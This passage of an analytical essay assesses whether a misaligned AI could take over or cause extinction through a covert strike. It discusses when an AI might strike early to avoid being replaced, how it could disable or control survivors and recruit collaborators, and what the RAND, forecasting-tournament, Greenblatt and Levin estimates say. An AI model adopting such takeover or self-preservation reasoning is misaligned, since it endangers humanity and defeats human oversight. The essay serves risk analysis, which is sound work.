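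So an AI that strikes early would risk failing once the people who maintain it are dead, but if it waited for industrial independence, it would give up the small footprint that makes a covert strike so frightening.

Waiting might be safer for the AI than this suggests, because it might not have to hide anything. Companies would want to buy robots that could run a data centre or a mine, and Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work. AI Impacts thinks people could more easily notice an AI making chips than tell whether it was deceiving them about its aims. That is probably true, but noticing a robot factory doesn't help if everyone considers it a good investment. In *AI 2027*, people openly build the robots that later replace them.

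The AI could also strike before it had every factory it needed, if it were confident enough that it could build the rest before its hardware failed. Whether to accept that risk depends on what would happen if it waited. Suppose an AI cares only about eventually gaining control and has a 70% chance of doing so by waiting. It should strike early only if doing so has a better than 70% chance of leaving it alive and in control. If its developers are about to replace it with another model, waiting might give it almost no chance, and even a 5% chance from an early strike would be better. AI's dependence on people therefore protects them least when an AI believes it has little time left.

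### An attacker that does not plan to survive

All of this assumes that the attacker wants to survive. AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would want to, because it could not pursue them after its computers stopped. An AI without long-term goals might not care about surviving, but it would also have less reason to seize power or kill everyone.

An AI's dependence on human labour deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it and cares whether the AI survives. AI Impacts compares the strike to murder-suicide, which some people commit. An AI might have a goal that humanity's death would fulfil, and no reason to keep existing afterwards. A person or group that wanted everyone dead might use an AI to plan the attack without caring whether it survived. An AI might also want to survive but wrongly believe that it could do so without people.

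Such an attacker wouldn't need robots and factories, so its preparations could stay small. But before its electricity failed, it would have to kill everyone or start something that would. An AI with its own industry could spend decades searching for people its first attack missed, while one that relied on an unattended grid might have only days or weeks. If the grid-dependent AI had missed 1% of humanity, about 83 million people could still be alive when it lost power.

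## Would disabling people be enough?

An AI trying to rule the world might leave 83 million people alive if they couldn't stop it. It could prevent effective resistance until people were no longer a threat to it.

Disabling humanity seems much easier than killing everyone, because an attack would not have to reach the many people who could never threaten an AI. But unlike extinction, it might not be permanent, since people who have lost their governments and communications will try to rebuild them.

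### What resistance requires

However many people survive, they can stop the AI only if they know what happened, can communicate with one another and organise, have the means to act, and have a target they can reach.

In one possible outcome, 80 million people survive, scattered at random across the world with no working communications. In another, the only survivors are 800,000 people in an island state that closed its borders in time.

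| Condition | 80 million scattered survivors | 800,000 people in one island state |
|---|---|---|
| Know what happened | Each sees only the deaths nearby | Officials and scientists can compare reports |
| Communicate | Face to face at first, perhaps later by radio | Local phones and broadcasts still work |
| Organise | Almost no existing team survives whole | The government, police and companies still function |
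| Have the means to act | Equipment on every continent, but few complete crews | Small armed forces with few ships or aircraft |
| Reach a target | Some live near the AI's computers but may not know it | The AI's computers may all be overseas |

The scattered group is a hundred times larger but would be weaker at first. If each person has a 1% chance of surviving, a given five-person team has a one in ten billion chance of surviving intact, and a power station with 200 workers would have about two left. The island state would lose none of its teams, so it would probably be the greater danger to the AI in the first few weeks.

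A few years later, the scattered survivors might be more dangerous than the island state. A city of ten million would contain nearly 100,000 of them, enough to form a local government once they found one another. They would have far more tools, vehicles and spare parts than they could use, while the island state might be running out of fuel. Which group is the greater threat depends on how long the AI needs people to remain helpless.

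Large numbers also help because only one group has to succeed. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of survivors, and each has a 30% chance of meeting each of the five conditions. Each group then has a 0.24% chance of meeting all five, but the chance that at least one does is 91%, assuming the groups succeed or fail independently. If the AI's computers are instead within reach of every group or of none, the chance falls to about 30%, and adding more groups barely raises it. Better knowledge of where powerful AIs run would then help more than extra survivors.

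### Control first, killing later

Even if many people would survive a very deadly disease, as Vermeer calculates, they might not stay in charge. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The country had nine million inhabitants, so the bombing killed about one in 8,000. If an AI could likewise force humanity to submit, it could kill people later by any method and at any speed, because nobody could stop it.

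Once the Germans controlled the Netherlands, for example, they deported and murdered more than 100,000 of its Jews, about three-quarters of the Jewish population.

An AI might cause human extinction without wanting people dead. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* suggests that it might ignore remote communities as long as they did not start to rebuild civilisation. Its industry could then grow until factories and power plants covered the land, or until the planet was too hot for people to live on. This scenario assumes that the AI has uncontested control and cares about nothing human.

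The control-first argument is a good reply to the claim that humanity would be safe if many people survived. But an AI with uncontested control has already achieved industrial independence or found people to work for it. The argument describes what could happen after an AI gains control, but doesn't explain how one covert strike would secure that control.

Rotterdam doesn't explain it either. The German army had invaded four days earlier, and the fighting had killed more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers. Germany then threatened to bomb Utrecht. The Dutch commander knew who was attacking and what would happen if he fought on, and most of his troops obeyed when he surrendered. After a covert strike, survivors might not know they had an enemy, and there might be nobody with the authority to surrender for them. The AI could announce itself and make demands, but it would then lose the protection of secrecy.

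In Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes how AIs might defeat humanity. He counts enslaving or forcibly containing everyone as defeat, as well as killing everyone, so defeat doesn't require extinction. His example starts with an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The same amount of computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

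These AIs would still need somewhere safe from people who might switch them off. Karnofsky imagines them acquiring a "headquarters", perhaps through human allies, where they could run computers and build military equipment. It would eventually become strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. He compares the AIs to people before a revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance to win together.

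This is an account of how AIs could win a long contest. A hidden strike might be part of it, but the AIs win because they keep gaining numbers, property and allies, and they could hold on to what they won. The argument gives little reason to think an AI would succeed if it attacked before it had any of these.

### Small armies that conquered empires

Some historical conquests seem to show that a small force can win without first becoming stronger than everyone else. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had some 40,000 soldiers nearby, and took the city of Cuzco in 1533. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, yet by 1513 he had seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean.

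All three started with little support from home. Cortés knew almost nothing about the empire he was invading and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. If better strategy and diplomacy explain these victories, an AI might need only a modest advantage over people to do something similar. It could turn human factions against one another and advise the winners until it was the real ruler. An AI could then take over without the untested technology described in *AGI Ruin*.

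Historians give the conquerors' allies much of the credit. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling the Aztec empire a "blatant falsehood". Tlaxcala, an independent state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, fought the Spaniards before joining them. It then supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food and a place to retreat to. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall also denies that a few Spaniards rapidly brought down great empires. According to a Publishers Weekly review of his book, native allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, making the conquest partly a civil war.

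Smallpox also contributed to the collapse of Aztec resistance, according to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*. The textbook account in Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* attributes the conquests to a combination of causes, including the Spaniards' boldness, their guns and horses, and divisions within both empires.

These objections weaken the comparison less than they might seem to. An AI could also look for allies, and in most covert-strike stories the attack is itself an epidemic. Disease does not explain Albuquerque's success, although he had to capture only ports rather than subdue whole societies.

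It is hard to say how much an epidemic weakens a society. Suppose an empire is 1,000 times as powerful as its invaders and loses 90% of its people. If its power falls in proportion, it is still 100 times as powerful as they are. If the deaths also destroy its chain of command and it loses 99.9% of its power, the two sides are equal. The comparison of scattered survivors with an island state suggests that this larger loss of power is realistic, at least for a while.

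The conquests are good evidence that a small, skilful group can exploit divisions within a much larger population, but poor evidence that a single covert strike would be enough. The Spaniards were visible, and they bargained with people who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs or Incas. Carballo explains that the Tlaxcaltecs expected a distant ruler who would mostly leave them alone, because that was how local empires worked. An AI could deceive its allies in a similar way, but they would need to be alive, organised and able to help.

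Inca resistance also continued after the capital, Cuzco, fell. An Inca government held out in the mountains until 1572, almost four decades later.

### When the weaker side outlasts the stronger

Guerrillas have defeated much stronger armies. The Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989 after nearly a decade of war, and the United States failed to save South Vietnam. An AI facing millions of hostile survivors might have similar trouble.

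RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, examined 89 insurgencies with a median length of ten years. Governments won more often than not in the long run, and their chances rose slightly as a war went on, although the relationship was weak. So survival alone is not enough for insurgents to win.

Among insurgencies with a clear result, those with support from another state won about twice as often as they lost. When that support stopped completely, they lost about four times as often as they won. Insurgents also rarely succeeded without a sanctuary where they could rest and train. These are correlations, and states may prefer to support insurgents who already look likely to win. Still, they suggest another reason one working state could matter more than many scattered survivors. Guerrillas on other continents would have no sponsor unless a country had stayed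 healthy, and an island state might provide both supplies and a safe base.

The ten-year median matters even if the insurgents usually lose. A human government can survive a ten-year rebellion because its people raise children, grow food and repair things during the fighting. An AI without its own industry might run out of power or working hardware before it could defeat the insurgents, even if it was slowly winning.

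In other ways, an AI could be a tougher opponent than the United States or the Soviet Union. Colonial powers defeated rebellions more often in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth. One explanation is that their voters lost interest, rival superpowers began to oppose them and their local collaborators disappeared. An AI would have no voters and perhaps no rival superpower, but it would still need collaborators unless machines could replace them.

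The AI also would not have to be popular. An extract from *Bullets Not Ballots* (Army Times, 2021) rejects the idea that governments defeat insurgents by winning over the population with reforms. In this account, a government wins when its armed forces dominate all the others, which takes both violence and accommodation. An AI might manage both, but a single strike would provide only the violence.

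### How many guards would an AI need?

Military planners have tried to estimate how many troops it takes to control a population. The Dupuy Institute's *How Many Troops Are Needed To Defeat An Insurgency?* summarises several studies from the 2000s, all of which found some relationship between troop numbers and results. A well-known benchmark from the analyst James Quinlivan is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. The US Army's counterinsurgency manual endorsed his approach in 2006, but by 2014 American doctrine no longer included a benchmark, according to Small Wars Journal. Researchers disagree partly because they define success differently, and because some count a country's whole population while others count only people in the area of the fighting.

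The benchmark is thus only a rough guide, especially for machines. For all 8.3 billion people, it gives a force of 166 million. The robot factories in *AI 2027*, which make a million robots a month, would take nearly 14 years to build that many. The force would be 1.6 million for 80 million survivors, or less than two months' production, and 16,000 for 800,000 survivors. One robot might replace several soldiers, and good surveillance could reduce the numbers further. But an AI with a small footprint would struggle to assemble even the smallest of these forces.

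Killing some people therefore reduces the number of guards needed to control the rest, but it also makes it harder to recruit guards from among the survivors. Studies of past conflicts find that an occupier needs fewer troops overall when more of them are recruited locally.

Germany occupied the Netherlands in this way. The queen and her ministers fled to England, but the system of government remained intact and Nazi sympathisers replaced only a few senior officials, according to Joods Monument's *Civil administration*. Each ministry had several dozen German supervisors, and Dutch officials could do nothing without a supervisor's initials, NL Times (2023) reports. Even with a dozen ministries, that would be only several hundred supervisors for nine million people, though an army and police backed them.

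Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, studied this and other occupations and concluded that ruthless invaders can make industrial societies work for them. A review of the book in Times Higher Education, *Vassals can be good for you*, suggests that occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis if their army had stayed loyal and brutal and the Allies had not intervened. No outside army would rescue people from an AI that controlled the whole world, so Liberman's evidence seriously challenges the hope that they would eventually free themselves.

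However, Germany also relied on the countries it controlled for essential supplies, according to the European history encyclopaedia EHNE. Cooperation weakened when Germany began to look as if it might lose. Munitions of the Mind, a University of Kent blog, describes mayors and other local officials in several countries changing their positions after the winter of 1942–43. An AI whose power supply was visibly failing could likewise lose its collaborators when it most needed their help.

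### Keeping people disabled

Most forms of disablement wear off. People recover from illness, repair radios and choose new leaders. Suppose a strike leaves 10,000 communities disorganised, and 5% of those still disorganised recover each month. About 4,600 communities will have recovered after one year, and about 8,400 after three. An AI that needed people out of action for only a week could ignore this recovery, but one that needed three years to build robots would have to attack repeatedly, and each new attack would give people another chance to identify it.

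It would also be hard to disable people for long without killing them. Enough people aboard the *Tahiti* stayed well or recovered for the ship to reach England. If nearly everyone in the world were too ill to work for several months, hardly anyone could bring them water or food, and most would die. An attack that disabled people for that long without killing them would have to leave them able to look after themselves, and people who can do that can usually organise as well.

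Disabling people is harder than killing them if many stay healthy and the AI needs years to become independent. During those years, it would have to watch them, interrupt their repairs and perhaps feed those who worked for it. The AI in the strong claim would struggle to do any of this because it has no robots or human army when it strikes.

Disabling people is easier when the AI needs them disabled only briefly, when the survivors are few and isolated, or when people depend on the AI, as they depend on Sable for treatment in the story by Yudkowsky and Soares. Once an AI has millions of robots, as in *AI 2027*, it can indefinitely prevent people from regrouping.

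## How likely do analysts think a complete outcome is?

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They excluded every outcome short of the death of all humans, including the collapse of society.

The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they then tried to disprove it. The word "conclusively" makes that hard, because a scenario that only might cause extinction would not disprove the hypothesis.

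### Three routes to extinction

RAND examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. It found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.

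The team found disease harder to dismiss, and thought a deliberately designed attack could probably kill nearly everyone it infected and spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening, and an AI would have to find a way to kill them too. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but the study's conclusion is weaker. The team could not determine whether this route was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length.

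Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The study calls this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, though it describes the role of an AI as unclear. This would not be a small covert strike, because somebody would have to manufacture hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas without international monitors noticing.

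On any of the three routes, RAND concluded, an AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
4. the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of these would fail. This excludes the case where an AI kills everyone and then stops working. RAND requires the AI to survive because it doubts that the first attack would reach everyone. Someone would have to follow up against the isolated communities while the people who maintain the AI were dead or dying.

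So RAND's route to extinction by disease is a campaign that begins with a strike. The study mentions that the rest of the campaign might be unnecessary, because even a surviving population large enough to recover would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster and could die out. But that might take centuries, which would give the survivors time to rebuild.

### Objections to the study

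The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to draw public attention to such dangers, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The group argues that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods people already know, and that it is hard to predict the plans of something much smarter than oneself. It also makes the control-first argument, that an AI could take power and kill people later.

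In the discussion below the reply, one reader defended RAND, arguing that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, so critics ought to offer at least one method that would work. RAND examined only three routes, which isn't enough to show that extinction is impossible, but critics would need more than a list of untested routes to show that it is possible. Any attack would also have to reach isolated communities, and that problem would disappear only if the AI had something like the manufacturing technology in *AGI Ruin*.

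The Observatory objects that RAND assumes generally capable robots would have to be common before an AI could carry out a biological attack. It argues that such robots may not be far off, and that an AI could hire or persuade people instead. But RAND did consider human help. In the passages in The Sociable, it wrote that an AI would need either human assistance or capable robots to act in the physical world. People could help before the attack, but a successful attack would kill most of them before the follow-up action.

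The reply's criticism of tone is fairer. It calls RAND's main conclusion "vastly overconfident" and points out that the full study expresses more concern than Vermeer's short commentary suggests. For instance, the study treats two ways an AI might cause nuclear weapons to be used as serious risks, and sets them aside only because a nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone.

RAND did not estimate the probability of any route. Vermeer notes that forecasters often give AI a 0 to 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but says his team doubted that such numbers were of much use to policymakers.

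### The forecasting tournament of 2022

One of the largest collections of such estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events. The rest were mostly experts on particular dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

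Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and finally showed everyone the arguments and forecasts of other groups. Participants could change their answers at every stage, and typically spent dozens of hours in total. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then, it also rewarded participants on some questions for predicting what the others would say.

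The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says that perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify, since even the Black Death took decades to kill a comparable share of the world's people. The tournament defined "extinction" as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people, so a disaster that left 4,000 healthy people on one island would have counted.

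The table gives each group's median forecast. The figures for all causes come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and those for engineered diseases from *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024).

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
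| An engineered disease kills over 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% |
| An engineered disease kills over 10% of people | 0.85% | 4% |
| Extinction from an engineered disease | 0.01% | 1% |

Experts and superforecasters differ by about a factor of two on the risk of catastrophes and by a factor of a hundred on the risk of extinction by engineered disease. Before the tournament, the experts put that extinction risk at 1% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.1%. After months of argument, the experts' estimate had not changed and the superforecasters' had fallen to 0.01%.

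It is hard to know whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. The experts know more about the dangers, but people who already worry about a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. The institute has begun checking the forecasts that have come due, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, partly to learn whether forecasters who were more accurate in the short run hold particular views about the long run. Such a link would be useful but indirect evidence about an event nobody has observed.

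The forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### If an engineered pandemic happens, how often does it end in extinction?

The table's figures combine two judgements, how likely an engineered pandemic is and how bad it would be. Only the second matters here, because we are assuming the strike has happened. Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, separated the two while studying whether faster scientific progress is worth the danger that it helps terrorists. He estimates that if an engineered pandemic occurs, the chance of extinction is 0.2% based on the superforecasters' numbers and 3.9% based on the experts'.

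To get there, Clancy imagines a "time of perils" that begins suddenly when biotechnology becomes advanced enough. For the experts, he dates it from 2037. He first raises their forecasts slightly, to describe a future in which neither AI nor some other disaster has changed the world beyond recognition. This turns their 1% chance of extinction by engineered disease into 1.43%. He assumes that such an extinction is impossible before 2037 and equally likely in every year afterwards. Spread over 63 years, 1.43% comes to about 0.023% a year. From the experts' other forecasts he estimates that the yearly chance of any engineered pandemic in that period is 0.58%, and

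0.023% ÷ 0.58% ≈ 3.9%

The same steps for the superforecasters give 0.00016% ÷ 0.08%, or 0.2%.

A "pandemic" here is one that kills more than 1% of humanity, or about 83 million people today. The 3.9% is also less reliable than it looks. If the yearly chance of a pandemic stayed at 0.58% until 2100, the chance of at least one by then would be roughly 30%, about twice what the experts' adjusted forecast implies. Clancy knew that the forecasts pointed to a lower rate after 2050 but kept the higher one. That was cautious for his purpose, but it lowers the estimate here. Dividing the experts' 1% by their 10.25% instead gives nearly 10%.

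The estimated chance of extinction also depends on the size of the pandemic. The medians in the table imply that, among engineered diseases that kill more than a tenth of humanity, about one in 85 would cause extinction according to the superforecasters, and one in four according to the experts. These figures are rough, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the next. Still, one in four is a high estimate from people who had thought about the subject for months, so the 3.9% offers little reassurance to a reader who trusts the experts.

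It is uncertain how well these estimates apply to an AI. Clancy considered human terrorists and expressly excluded dangers from unaligned AI. A terrorist group might release something it barely understood, while an AI that was able to wait would attack only when it expected to succeed. The figures may therefore be too low for a superintelligent attacker, though an AI forced to act early might do no better than the terrorists.

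### Deaths after an AI takeover

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power and estimates how many people would die. On average across the possibilities, he expects about half of those now living to die, and he puts the chance of literal extinction at around 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

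"Extinction" here means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover, so most of the 25% does not involve a sudden attack. Greenblatt divides the 25% roughly as follows.

| Cause of extinction | Chance, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| The AIs' industry expands until people can't survive | 15% |
| Killing that helps the AIs take or keep power | 5%* |
| The AIs actively want people dead | 4% |

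*If industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.

The 5% is the closest thing in these notes to an estimate for a covert strike, although it also covers wars, failed attempts by other AIs and later massacres. If industrial expansion has not caused extinction, Greenblatt expects this whole category to kill about 25% of people on average, which today would be about two billion.

His largest number depends on what the AIs want. He argues that once they control everything, keeping people alive would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a faint wish to spare humanity might therefore be enough. That wish might come from their training, or from the hope that other civilisations that care about such things would reward them. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least this faint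 wish, and a 20% chance that it would fail anyway, for instance because they were impatient or were racing one another. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that the AIs would have the wish and that it would be enough.

Other people doubt the 85%, and one commenter on the post would put it at no more than 10 to 15%. On Greenblatt's method, that would cut the chance that the wish saves people from 70% to about 10%, even if the AIs' abilities stayed the same. In the forum discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, another critic points out that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be a galaxy, and that an AI that slightly preferred living humans to dead ones might prefer the galaxy by much more. Greenblatt answers that he means an AI that would give up the galaxy to keep humans alive, as most people would refuse to kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy.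 This clarifies his claim but doesn't show that AIs would resemble people in this way.

Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs are likely to kill a larger share of humanity while taking over, because they would have more trouble securing power without mass killing. A stronger AI might take over while killing almost no one, and leave people alive afterward if it cared about them a little. Keeping people alive might also help an AI that still needed human allies.

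### Levin's higher estimate

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, accepts much of this approach but thinks a middling death toll is unlikely. He expects either relatively few deaths or nearly complete extermination:

- a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people
- an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%
- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant that lives in zoo-like captivity.

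He says this means about 89% of people would die on average if there were a takeover, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. He doesn't show his calculation, but the result is 89% if no takeover happens in the 63% of futures with few deaths, and if the middle group averages 50% killed. Deaths then come to 29 + 4 = 33 points out of 37. On that reading, his figure leaves out takeovers with hardly any deaths, which Greenblatt includes. If these made up another ten points, the average would fall to 33 out of 47, or 70%. Some of the gap between the two men's estimates may therefore come from which cases they count as takeovers.

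The remaining disagreement is substantive. Levin thinks people would fight back if machines were making the planet uninhabitable, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. He also argues that societies absorb damage until their defences fail and then suffer far more, as when an epidemic overwhelms the hospitals. He compares the outcome to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers.

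The point about failing defences fits what would happen after a long blackout. The comparison with aircraft is weaker because passengers sit in one cabin and hit the ground together, whereas an attack on humanity would have to reach people in cities, forests, submarines and island states with closed borders. For a single strike, these differences make partial outcomes much more likely than they are in a crash. The differences matter less if the AI survives with its own industry and keeps attacking, which is the case Levin mainly has in mind.

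He also doubts that a rogue AI would be as rational as Greenblatt supposes. He writes that current AI systems that defy people have usually lapsed into something like delusion or conscious malice, and that a future one might try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. If so, its need for human maintainers would not deter it.

### Different questions, different numbers

These estimates run from 0.01% to 89%, but they measure different things.

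| Source | What it takes for granted | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Nothing | Fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, any cause | 1% or 6% |
| Tournament | Nothing | The same, from an engineered disease | 0.01% or 1% |
| Clancy | An engineered disease kills over 1% of people | Fewer than 5,000 people | 0.2% or 3.9% |
| Greenblatt | Misaligned AIs have taken over | Everyone dead within 300 years | 25% |
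| Levin | Apparently, that superintelligence exists | Extinction or a tiny captive remnant | 29% |
| Levin | An AI takeover | Average share of people killed | 89% |

None of these estimates is the chance that one covert strike by an AI with a small footprint would succeed, and that chance can't be calculated from them. Suppose AIs attempted 100 such strikes, 20 of them led to a takeover, and humanity went extinct after five of those 20. The chance of extinction given a takeover would be 25%, while the chance that a given strike ended in extinction would be 5%. The 80 failures, some of which might have killed billions of people, would not affect the 25%. If an AI killed everyone and then lost its own electricity, that would probably not count as a takeover either, because nobody would be left in power.

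The estimates also differ in whether they count disempowerment. If an AI ruled forever over eight billion living people, that would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under the tournament's definitions, but Greenblatt would count it as a takeover with no deaths.

More recent work also addresses different questions. Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study, has since worked with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux on a model of how people might gradually lose control over their own choices. Boudreaux warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when this happens, unlike in a sudden strike. In September 2026, Axios reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity within the next decade, but "non-zero" could mean anything from one in ten thousand or less to one in four or more.
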